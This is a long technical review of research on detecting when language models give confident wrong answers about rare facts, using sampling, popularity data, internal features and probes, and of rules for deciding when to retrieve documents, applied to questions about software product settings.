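Semantic entropy went from the best signal to the worst on self-consistent errors, and was often worse than chance. In these errors, the model gives the same wrong answer across samples, so entropy is about 0. Correct answers sometimes vary, so the errors can look more reliable. Larger models made fewer errors that varied across samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, the remaining errors may therefore be harder to detect by sampling.

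The sampling temperature affects how many errors count as self-consistent. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a wrong one-token answer and 0.1 to the right one. At a temperature of 1, 15 samples would all be wrong about 21% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.988, and all 15 samples would be wrong about 83% of the time. Sampling at a higher temperature would therefore expose some of these errors, but not those where the model assigns nearly all of the probability to the wrong answer.

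Product names seem especially likely to produce such errors, because naming conventions make one guess more likely than the others. CodeGemma, for example, might well repeat the function name it invented for Microsoft's cloud in every sample. None of these studies tested this on product instructions.

A second model can catch some errors that the first makes repeatedly. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. But different models can share mistakes. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names, and *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites evidence from Ding that confident errors recur across models from different companies. Agreement between two models is better evidence than one model's agreement with itself, but it doesn't replace checking the product's documentation.

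### What doubt reveals about rarity

A model can answer a rare question confidently if a common answer seems to fit. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six older models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured confidence as average token probability and estimated popularity from Wikipedia data. Average confidence in wrong answers was 0.765. About 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, depending on the subject, were more popular than the right ones. Its wrong answers about players' birthplaces often repeated the same well-known cities, and only 13% of them were distinct.

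Confidence was much more closely related to the model's answer than to how common the subject of the question was. When Qwen2.5 32B named the directors of films, its confidence had a rank correlation of 0.60 with how often the film and the chosen director appeared together in Wikipedia, but only 0.10 with the film's popularity, with the other popularity measures held fixed in each case. Low confidence is therefore a reason to check an answer, but high confidence is weak evidence that the question was about something common.

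Multiple-choice questions show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 regardless of how popular the chosen option was, while accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular.

Token probability may still be useful for rare questions. Kim and Kang cite a 2024 finding by Ni and others that token probability was a better guide than stated confidence on less common questions. But Ni and others measured token probability after a prompt that also asked for confidence, and such a prompt favoured token probability in Kim and Kang's own tests.

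When Ni and colleagues combined token probability with their popularity measures, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and confidence matched correctness in 84% of cases, up from 77%. The popularity data evidently contained information that the token probabilities lacked. A similar correction for product instructions would need a count of how often each menu name or option appears with that product. Such counts are easier to obtain for functions in public code than for the settings of a little-known app.

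## Familiarity signals inside the model

Software that reads a model's internal calculations might detect an unfamiliar subject before the model starts its answer, even without counts from the training data. Researchers have found such signals for the names of people, places and songs. The signals are less reliable when the name is famous but the detail is rare, as in many questions about products.

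### Features for known and unknown names

At each layer, a model computes a list of numbers for every token it reads. This list is the token's hidden state, and its individual numbers can be hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the hidden state as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. It learns to reconstruct the original from as few non-zero entries as possible. Each entry is a feature, and many features turn out to represent one recognisable thing, such as a topic. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, used an autoencoder that turns about 3,600 numbers from Google's Gemma 2 9B into 131,072 features, of which about 30 are active at a time. The reconstruction is

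x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

where x is the hidden state, aⱼ is how active feature j is, dⱼ is a fixed list of numbers that gives the feature's direction, and b is a constant.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.

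They then checked which features were active at the last token of each name. A feature that was active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would have a separation score of 0.85. To find general features, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types of name and took the highest-ranked ones. One was active on the known names "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the unknown names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

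To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state:

x_new = x + αdⱼ

With the unknown-name feature added, Gemma 2 2B abstained on almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. The same change made it decline to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name feature reduced abstentions slightly. In one example, the model had declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but invented an answer once the feature was added. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights made it abstain much less often.

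The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The additions were about twice the size of the hidden state, so the experiments show that these features can cause or prevent abstention, but not how much they matter in ordinary use. Because the labels came from the model's answers, "unknown" means the model could not recall facts about the name, which is not quite the same as the name being rare in training.

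### Abstaining by default

A March 2025 article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular token. The model named pickleball when they had it continue a sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, but when a user asked the assistant the same question, it replied that it could find no definite record of him.

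The graphs suggest that abstaining is the assistant's default. A group of "can't answer" features was active for any user question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened this group. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the group, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

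Other interventions fit this explanation less well. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model abstain on the Jordan question, and changes to feature activations generally had to be large to have an interesting effect. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The "I don't know" pathway also responds to things other than missing knowledge. In a preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the same model could give the square root of 27, but output "I don't know" when told to act as a preschool student. The role had strengthened the features for not knowing. A developer who used these features to gauge rarity would have to account for such instructions.

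### Estimating training frequency

Neither study counted how often the names had appeared in training. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, made such counts for three models with public training data and compared them with how simply each model represented a relation, such as the one between musicians and their instruments.

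To complete "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to turn its hidden state for Miles Davis into one that produces "trumpet". The calculation runs through many layers, but for some relations a single linear formula approximates it well for nearly every subject:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here, s is the subject's hidden state at a middle layer, and o is the final hidden state that produces the answer. W is a table of numbers and b is a list of numbers, both estimated from eight examples of the relation. The researchers tested each formula by using it to edit one subject's hidden state so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. The causality score is the share of edits that worked.

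Average causality was above 0.9 for relations whose subjects and answers had appeared together at least about 1,000 times on average for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo 1B, regardless of how early in training the model reached that number. Causality correlated more strongly with how often subject and answer appeared together (0.82) than with how often the subject (0.66) or the answer (0.59) appeared alone.

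But a model can learn a fact from far fewer than 1,000 mentions. Given five worked examples, OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. The causality score for that relation was just 44%. A linear formula is therefore a sign of heavy exposure, but a model can still answer correctly without one.

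Merullo and colleagues then trained a regression to estimate frequency from causality, similar scores and the model's probability for the right answer. On relations it had not been trained on, the regression estimated how often an answer such as "The Beatles" had appeared to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Its average error was 2.1 on a natural logarithmic scale, which is a factor of about eight. When the regression used only the model's probabilities and accuracy, the error was 4.2, a factor of about 67.

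The regression also worked to some extent on a model it wasn't fitted on. When it was fitted on OLMo and applied to GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. When it was fitted on GPT-J and applied to OLMo, the figures were 49% and 41%. Individual estimates could be far off. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the estimate was 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

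For product questions, the more useful number is how often a product and a setting appeared together. Estimates for pairs were off by a factor of about seven on average. This was barely better than guessing the average, because the pairs in the data had fairly similar counts. The method requires the model's weights, another model with known training counts, and the right answers to the questions it measures. It could therefore help a researcher estimate how often a type of fact appeared in a model's training data, but it can't check a new question unless someone supplies the answer.

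### Probes that predict correct answers

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a hidden state. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on six open models to predict whether each would answer a question correctly. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They then averaged the hidden states for questions the model went on to get right (μ₁) and for those it got wrong (μ₀). A new question with hidden state h gets the score

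(h − μ) · w / |w|

where w = μ₁ − μ₀ and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The higher the score, the more the question resembles those the model answered correctly.

The researchers trained the probes on TriviaQA and tested them on other subjects. For comparison, they trained predictors that received only the text of the question and nothing from inside the model. These are the ranges of AUROC across the six models:

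| Test questions | Hidden-state probe | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68 to 0.83 | 0.58 to 0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73 to 0.88 | 0.66 to 0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59 to 0.77 | 0.57 to 0.64 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.60 |

Most of the text-only predictors did slightly better than the probes on the trivia used for training. A high score on familiar kinds of question is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects what the model knows, since the probe may only have learned which topics are hard. The probes did better than the text-only predictors on new factual subjects, but failed on mathematics problems. About 160 labelled questions were enough to train probes with robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of more than 48,000.

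Other work also suggests that transfer has limits. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, but generally failed on new kinds of task. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends always testing a detector on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Chen and colleagues did this with a probe that used 100 selected features of Gemma 2 9B, and reported that it beat earlier methods, but their test dataset was TriviaQA. A probe trained on trivia may therefore not work on procedural questions, such as those about menu paths.

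In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested probes on the OLMo 2 models against real counts of how often names appeared in the training data. They wrote multiple-choice questions about names that were common in that data and names that appeared exactly once, and other questions about events after the models' release. The probe score below measures how well a linear probe separated right answers from wrong ones in the 32-billion-parameter model, where 50 is about chance.

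| Subject of the question | Answers correct | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Common names | 92% | 72 |
| Names seen once | 68% | 84 |
| Events after release | 44% | 51 |

The smallest model had the same probe score of 84 on names seen once, but answered only 54% of questions about them correctly. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had encoded rare facts it could not recall, but that doesn't follow from these two numbers, because the probe only predicts whether an answer is right. A model could lack nearly half the facts and still have hidden states that show which ones it lacks.

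The result for later events is also hard to interpret. The researchers kept only questions that three OLMo 2 models had failed in all 11 attempts without answer options. Many of the correct choices were therefore probably lucky guesses, which may look the same inside the model as unlucky ones. When the largest model checked its own answers after reasoning step by step, it judged 84% of them correctly on academic topics from its training data, but only about half on later events.

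### A famous product with an obscure setting

The questions "In Microsoft Word, how do I turn on track changes?" and "In Microsoft Word, how do I change the hyphenation zone?" are identical up to and including "Word". A language model computes each hidden state from only the current token and the tokens before it, so a feature read at "Word" has the same value in both questions. For any set of questions that begin this way, a signal taken from the product's name has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than random scores.

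Software can avoid this problem by reading the hidden state at the end of the question, when the model has also processed the name of the setting. But a familiar name can still prevent the model from abstaining. In an example from the Transformer Circuits Thread article, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it responded that it could not confidently name one.

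Several of the known-name and known-answer features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model abstained. It had apparently recognised the name without knowing the detail. The model could make the same mistake with an obscure setting in Word, because recognising the product could suppress the features that would otherwise lead it to abstain.

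*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tested this problem on thousands of simple facts. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because the training text often mentions him and the city together. To find such errors, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* measured how much a model's prediction changed when the rest of the calculation could not draw on the subject's name. If it changed more than it did on average for correct answers, the error counted as associated with the subject. These are the AUROC scores for telling each kind of error from correct answers in Llama 3 8B:

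| Signal | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views for the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Part of this gap follows from the definition, which selects errors that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. Still, the gap means a detector can do well on average and miss most of the errors that draw on real knowledge of a famous subject. Training the model to abstain was also less effective for these errors. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of unassociated errors, the model abstained on 82% of new unassociated errors, while fine-tuning on 1,000 associated errors led it to abstain on only 33% of new associated ones. The model trained on unassociated errors also abstained on 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

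Associated errors were a minority, however, even among the subjects with the most page views, where about 70% of errors were of the kind that probes detect more easily. The scores of 0.91 and 0.93 come from a mix that includes many obscure subjects, so scores may be lower for popular ones, but probes can still sometimes detect that the model lacks a detail about a famous subject.

Like product questions, the Olympic medal questions in *No Answer Needed* ask for rare facts about well-documented subjects, such as the winner of a men's gymnastics team event at the 1948 Games. The probes trained on trivia did worse on these questions than on people or cities, although Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues attribute this to the questions being harder. One model gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, and the probe's score for that question was among the highest for any question the model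 answered incorrectly.

A signal based on the name can also make a model withhold correct answers. A model that abstains whenever it doesn't recognise a program's name would not give a menu path that it might have guessed correctly from convention.

No study seems to have tested these signals on product instructions, and the closest work is on code. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a probe to predict whether a small Qwen3 model's first attempt at a programming problem would pass its tests. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.88 on 444 problems before the model had written any code. Longer problems were harder, and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.66, but the probe still scored 0.84 after Di Cicco removed the effect of length. The problems ranged from easy to hard, so the probe may have detected general difficulty. Di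 Cicco did not measure how rare any of the functions were.

*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) describes classifiers for detecting hallucinated tool calls by agents, in areas such as health and financial calculations. The classifiers use the model's final-layer representations while it is producing the call, and each model needs its own classifier. This task is closer to checking a command option than to predicting trivia answers, but the paper does not compare common tools with rare ones.

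CloudAPIBench, the set of cloud tasks from Jain and colleagues, would suit a direct test. Its functions come from two famous companies. The StarCoder2 models have public weights, and it is largely known how often they saw each function in training. Researchers could train a probe on one company's functions and check whether it predicts errors on the other company's rare functions. For longer instructions, they would also need to read the hidden state before each menu name or option.

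### Who can read the signals

People who use a closed model through a website or API can see its text, and sometimes token probabilities, but not its hidden states. The company that runs the model can read them easily. Once they had the hidden states, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a probe in under three minutes on an ordinary processor. Computing a probe's score also takes far less computation than measuring semantic entropy, which requires generating several complete answers.

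Users can ask a closed model whether it recognises a name, but the reply may be wrong. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14% to 20% of invented names. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar bias in Gemma 2 2B, which leaned towards "Yes" when asked if it was sure it knew an unknown name.

Another option is to pass the closed model's answer through an open model and read the open model's hidden states. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses such probes to check whether an answer is faithful to a supplied document. They had an AUROC of 0.89, and leaving a model's answers out of the training data lowered the score by only about 0.02. But for two models that hallucinated in about 10% of their answers, a measure combining precision and recall was 0.40, compared with 0.76 overall. This method can help when the user has the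 product's manual. Without one, the open model's hidden states have the same drawback as its token probabilities, because they reflect only the open model's knowledge.

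## When to look the answer up

An uncertainty score improves an answer only if software acts on it. The software can use the score as a retrieval trigger, a rule for deciding whether to fetch a document before the model answers each question. Fetching a document every time can make some answers worse, because a search can return the wrong page and the model may then abandon an answer it would have got right from memory.

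### The decision rule

Retrieval is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than it costs:

rg + (1 − r)w − m > k

- r is the probability that the search finds the right page.
- g is the probability of a right answer given the right page.
- w is the probability of a right answer given a wrong page.
- m is the probability of a right answer from memory.
- k is the cost of retrieval in the same units. If avoiding the wait is worth a two-point drop in accuracy, k is 0.02.

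Suppose people ask for menu paths, and a search finds the right page 60% of the time. Given that page, the model answers correctly 90% of the time, so these searches lead to correct answers on 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of all questions. The other 40% of searches return a wrong page, and how much that hurts accuracy depends on the question.

| | From memory | After a wrong page | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
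| Common menu path | 85% | 50% | 54% + 0.4 × 50% = 74% |
| Rare menu path | 12% | 10% | 54% + 0.4 × 10% = 58% |

Before counting any cost, memory is better by 11 percentage points for the common path, and retrieval is better by 46 for the rare one. For retrieval to be the better choice, the search would have to find the right page more than 87.5% of the time for the common path, while 2.5% would be enough for the rare one.

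Wrong pages cause the whole loss on the common path. If the software could recognise and discard them, the model would fall back on memory in those cases and get 54% + 0.4 × 85% = 88% right, which is better than memory alone. (This assumes that memory is equally good whether or not the search succeeds.)

*Decide Then Retrieve* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule, retrieving when rg > m, which assumes that a model never answers correctly after a wrong page. That assumption makes little difference for rare facts but can lead to bad choices elsewhere. If a model gets 60% right from memory and 35% right after a wrong page, retrieval would give 68%, but rg is only 54%, so under the simpler rule the model would answer from memory.

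Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) proved in *Know Before You Fetch* how much a perfect trigger could gain. The rescue rate is the share of questions that retrieval changes from wrong to right, and the harm rate is the share it changes from right to wrong. A perfect trigger keeps every rescue and avoids every harm, so its accuracy exceeds that of always retrieving by the harm rate and that of never retrieving by the rescue rate. Its advantage over the better of those two policies is therefore the smaller of the two rates. If retrieval almost never does harm, even a perfect trigger is hardly better than retrieving every time.

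### Popularity as a trigger

Software can't observe these probabilities for a single question, so most triggers estimate only how likely the model is to be right from memory. Mallen and colleagues (2022) used popularity for this in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, covering 16 relations such as a film's director or a person's place of birth. They turned these facts into PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, using one template for each relation. They estimated each subject's popularity from its monthly Wikipedia page views.

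In tests of ten models from the OPT, GPT-Neo and GPT-3 families, accuracy rose with the subject's page views for almost every relation, and the link was stronger in larger models. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model and 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo. Larger size mostly helped with popular subjects. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo 25%, but on the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects they scored 19% and 16%.

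Accuracy also depended on the kind of fact the question asked for. Models did well on questions about which country something is in, even for obscure subjects, probably because the subjects' names contained clues.

The researchers then gave each model the top Wikipedia paragraph from a search. These are the results for GPT-3 with Contriever, a program that searches by meaning:

| From memory | With retrieval | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
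|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 24% | 83% |
| Right | Wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong | Right | 17% | 88% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval raised accuracy from 34% to 41%, but it also changed 10% of the answers from right to wrong, mostly when the retrieved paragraph did not contain the right answer. Retrieving only when it helped would have raised accuracy to 51%.

Mallen and colleagues built a trigger that retrieves only if the subject's page views are below a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each relation, choosing the value that gave the highest accuracy on a development set. The best version answered 46.5% of questions correctly, 5.3 percentage points more than any method that treated every question alike. When page views were above the threshold, this version had GPT-3 write its own background passage before answering, so its score is only roughly comparable with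 the 51%.

A retrieval threshold fitted to one model doesn't suit another. With a keyword search, GPT-3 used retrieval for 40% of the questions, while small models used it for nearly all of them because their memory was rarely the better source.

Page views are a poor basis for deciding when to look up product details. They measure interest in an article about the product, so every question about Microsoft Word gets the same score, however obscure the setting. Many small products have no article, and for rare products that do, Mozafari and colleagues found page views a weak guide to exposure. Page views also don't reflect changes between versions. When a company renames a menu, the path a model learned becomes wrong, even though the product is as popular as before.

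Separate thresholds for different kinds of question would be easier to apply to products. The keyboard shortcut for copying text is easy to guess in most programs, but the name of a configuration file option often isn't, so software could look up the answer to nearly every question about option names.

### Uncertainty as a trigger

Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *Retrieval as a Decision*, based a trigger on the gap between the two likeliest tokens. The model drafts the first 20 tokens of an answer without any documents, and the software computes

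U = (1/n) Σ e^(−gᵢ/3)

where n is the number of tokens in the draft and gᵢ is the gap at token i. They measured the gap in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. A gap of 6 means that the top token is about 400 times as probable as the runner-up, and it adds 0.14 to the sum. A gap of 0.3 means it is only 1.35 times as probable, and adds 0.90. The software retrieves if U exceeds a threshold.

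These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Questions | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Gap trigger | Share retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 80.8% | 67.6% | 83.8% | 0.1% |
| Natural Questions | 53.8% | 48.6% | 57.6% | 0.8% |
| PopQA | 35.2% | 24.8% | 36.6% | 10.8% |

Always retrieving lowered accuracy on all three sets, including PopQA, which has many obscure subjects. This is good evidence that retrieving every time can do harm. The evidence that the trigger beats never retrieving is weaker. Retrieving for 0.1% of questions can change at most 0.1% of the answers, so something else must have differed between the runs to produce a three-point gain on TriviaQA.

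Retrieval helped GPT-3 on PopQA in tests by Mallen and colleagues. Wang and colleagues used different models and search programs, and they indexed only part of Wikipedia, so the right page may sometimes have been missing. Retrieval will not necessarily help just because a subject is rare.

This trigger seems better suited to short answers than to instructions. A 20-token draft may end before the first menu name, and averaging can hide one doubtful token.

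Dong and colleagues compared a trigger with simple policies that ignore the question, such as always reading two passages or reading one for a random half of the questions. The trigger used the average log-probability of the model's answer from memory. They tested two Qwen3 models with both a small pool of passages collected for each question, which usually contained the answer, and an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The rescue and harm rates below are for reading five passages. The last column gives the trigger's advantage over the best simple policy, in percentage points, when each could read at most two passages per question on average.

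| Model and questions | Source | From memory | Five passages | Rescued | Harmed | Trigger's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, TriviaQA | Pool | 54.1% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% | 1.1 |
| 8B, Natural Questions | Pool | 23.7% | 65.9% | 44.3% | 2.1% | 0.2 |
| 8B, TriviaQA | Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% | 5.1 |
| 8B, Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 23.7% | 32.3% | 16.9% | 8.4% | 0.6 |
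| 32B, TriviaQA | Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% | 1.0 |
| 32B, Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 34.8% | 34.6% | 12.3% | 12.5% | 3.5 |

With the pools, retrieval did so little harm that there was almost none for the trigger to prevent. The possible gain was larger with Wikipedia, but the trigger achieved well under half of it. The 3.5-point advantage also shrank to about half a point under stricter marking.

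The trigger was more useful when passages were scarce. With a limit of one passage for every two questions, it beat the best simple policy in all seven main tests, by 1.0 to 7.5 points, because it gave the passages to the questions on which the model was least confident. The model's confidence was much less useful for deciding whether to read five passages instead of one.

A trigger of this kind also takes time, because the model has to answer from memory first. For the smaller model on TriviaQA with the pools, answering from memory took an estimated 107 milliseconds, compared with 146 for retrieving one passage and answering from it. The trigger therefore saves time only if it skips retrieval for more than 73% of questions (107/146), which would rarely happen with questions about obscure products.

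When a service hides token probabilities, software can use the model's stated confidence instead. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for an answer and a confidence level, then retrieved information if the confidence was below a threshold. The thresholds that worked best on a development set were 100% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini and 90% for Claude, so any stated confidence below 100% from the first two models triggered a search.

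The researchers scored answers by F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference, from 0 to 1. These are averages over 3,000 questions and the three models:

| Policy | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always retrieve | 0.467 | 5.0 | 1,202 |
| Confidence trigger | 0.483 | 4.0 | 1,540 |

Retrieving for the same number of questions chosen at random gave an F1 of 0.459, so the confidence scores carried some information. But using them to decide when to retrieve had only a small and uneven advantage over always retrieving. Only three of the 18 comparisons between the two were statistically significant, and one of those favoured always retrieving. On Natural Questions, Gemini skipped retrieval for more than half the questions and scored 0.368, compared with 0.415 when it always retrieved.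 GPT-5.5 rarely skipped retrieval, retrieving for at least 95.8% of the questions in every set.

Sah and colleagues include a cost term in their decision rule, but they chose the thresholds based only on quality. That is one reason the trigger could fetch 20% fewer passages and still use 28% more tokens.

### Searching partway through an answer

Instructions may contain only one detail that needs checking, so deciding just once, before the answer, whether to search can be too crude. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, had software decide after each step of a model's reasoning whether to pause and search. A small trained network makes the decision using a score that combines the model's stated confidence, how well the document collection covers the names in that step, and whether alternative continuations agree.

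They tested this on MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four linked facts. These are the results for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100:

| When it searches | F1 | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 48.7 | 0 |
| Once, before reasoning | 59.4 | 1.0 |
| At random steps | 62.7 | 1.8 |
| At fixed intervals | 65.4 | 3.4 |
| When trained to by reinforcement learning (Search-R1) | 66.8 | 2.4 |
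| When the step-level score is high | 71.2 | 1.8 |

Searching at random steps is the most informative comparison, because it used the same number of searches and scored 8.5 points lower. Removing the signal about names lowered the score by 2.1 points, with the largest effect on questions involving rare names. A procedure also links several details, so this design is more promising for instructions than a trigger that decides only once whether to search. However, MuSiQue consists of encyclopedia questions, and the software may find menu names harder to pick out than names of people and films.

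### Teaching a model when to search

Developers can also train the model itself to decide when to retrieve information. In *Self-RAG* (2023), a model learns to produce special tokens as it writes. One type indicates whether to retrieve. Others rate whether a passage is relevant and whether it supports the text fully, partially or not at all. According to *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), a separate critic model inserted these tokens into more than 150,000 training examples. The trained model can then produce the tokens without the critic.

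More recent methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes one such method, IKEA, which gives higher rewards for correct answers that needed fewer searches. IKEA trains on a balanced mix of questions that the model can and can't answer from memory.

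The penalty for each search has the same role as k in the decision rule. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and each search loses 0.05. In the menu example, searching for the rare path earns an average of 0.53, compared with 0.12 from memory, so the model should learn to search. For the common path, searching earns 0.69, compared with 0.85 from memory, so the model should learn to answer from memory. If the penalty were 0.5, searching for the rare path would earn only 0.08, less than the 0.12 from memory, and the model would learn to guess. With no penalty, a model has no reason to avoid a search that doesn't change its answer.

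*SAAS* (2026) tries to reduce unnecessary searching without causing this kind of guessing. During training, the model attempts each question with and without search to show whether it needed to search, and only unnecessary or redundant searches are penalised. Training repeats this comparison because the model learns to answer more questions without searching. It concentrates on reasoning before discouraging searches, so that the model doesn't collect rewards merely by avoiding them. Guo and colleagues did roughly the opposite when training their network, starting with a high penalty for searching and gradually lowering it.

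Without such training, a model may search far too little. Chen and colleagues had a language model judge whether each question needed a search. When Qwen2.5 7B was the judge, it called for a search on 0.1% of questions and answered 23% correctly, compared with 36% when every question was searched. When a model ten times as large was the judge, it called for a search on 51% of questions, and the smaller model's accuracy rose to 32%.

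Training can't fully solve the problem for products, because products change. A model may learn to answer a question from memory, and a later update to the product may make that answer wrong. The update doesn't change the model's weights, so it gives the model no signal to start searching.

### Whether to always retrieve for product questions

The case for always retrieving is stronger for product details than for trivia. Models often lack rare product details. They can also assign high confidence to a wrong detail that comes from an older version, a naming convention or a more popular product, and a trigger that searches only when the model is uncertain will miss these errors. A product's own manual is a small and relevant collection, more like the pools that Dong and colleagues used than like Wikipedia, so retrieval may rarely make answers worse. If most questions need a search anyway,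 running a trigger first mainly adds delay.

The case for looking up only some answers is stronger when the search is poor. With the deliberately poor search that Jain and colleagues used, always adding documentation lowered GPT-4o's overall score. Some questions also mention a product but need no information about it, such as how to choose a strong password for an account.

Models that are better at ignoring irrelevant pages could weaken the case for choosing when to look an answer up. Ignoring those pages can improve accuracy as much as finding better ones. In the menu example, if a model still answered the common question correctly 80% of the time after retrieving the wrong page, instead of 50%, its accuracy with retrieval would be 86%, slightly above the 85% from memory.

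On this evidence, software that has the right manuals should retrieve by default when a user asks for a menu name, option or setting. A trigger makes more sense when the software searches a large mixed collection, or when each search is slow or expensive. If the model decides whether to search, users can ask it to search and tell it which version they have.

### When the search fails

Sometimes the manual doesn't contain the answer. For *Question Answering over Electronic Devices* (2021), Nandy and colleagues collected 3,000 questions that customers had asked about Samsung televisions on Amazon. Annotators judged that the manual alone could answer only 1,028 of them (34%), so even a perfect search of the manual would fail on the rest. Other people had posted good answers on the forum, so the information often existed outside the manual.

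When a search returns the wrong page, a model may answer from memory instead. *HypRAG* (2026) describes a user who asked about the Bixby guide on a Samsung television. The right page explains that the guide is a tutorial, but one search program returned a page about picture quality. The model's reply described the guide as a personalised interface for reaching the television's settings. The reply was labelled "based on general knowledge", so the reader could at least tell that the description didn't come from the manual.

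A page for the wrong version is harder to notice, because it covers the right product and answers the right question. Pages for neighbouring versions may also be almost identical, so a search that ranks pages by similarity can easily return the wrong one. Software can reduce this risk by filtering pages by version before searching. If the user hasn't given a version, the software can state which one the answer applies to.

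A model given the right page may still replace an unusual procedure with the usual one. Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested this with four business processes, such as handling a sales order. They made two unusual versions of each process, one with the steps in reverse order and one with the step names shuffled. In the reversed sales order, staff send the confirmation first and receive the customer's inquiry last. Ten models then had to turn either a written description or a log of events into a formal diagram of the process.

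For each kind of input, the models attempted 80 diagrams of unusual processes. These are the numbers that clearly resembled the usual process more than the one in the input:

| Input | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to rely only on the input |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 27 of 80 | 13 of 80 |
| Event log | 20 of 80 | 10 of 80 |

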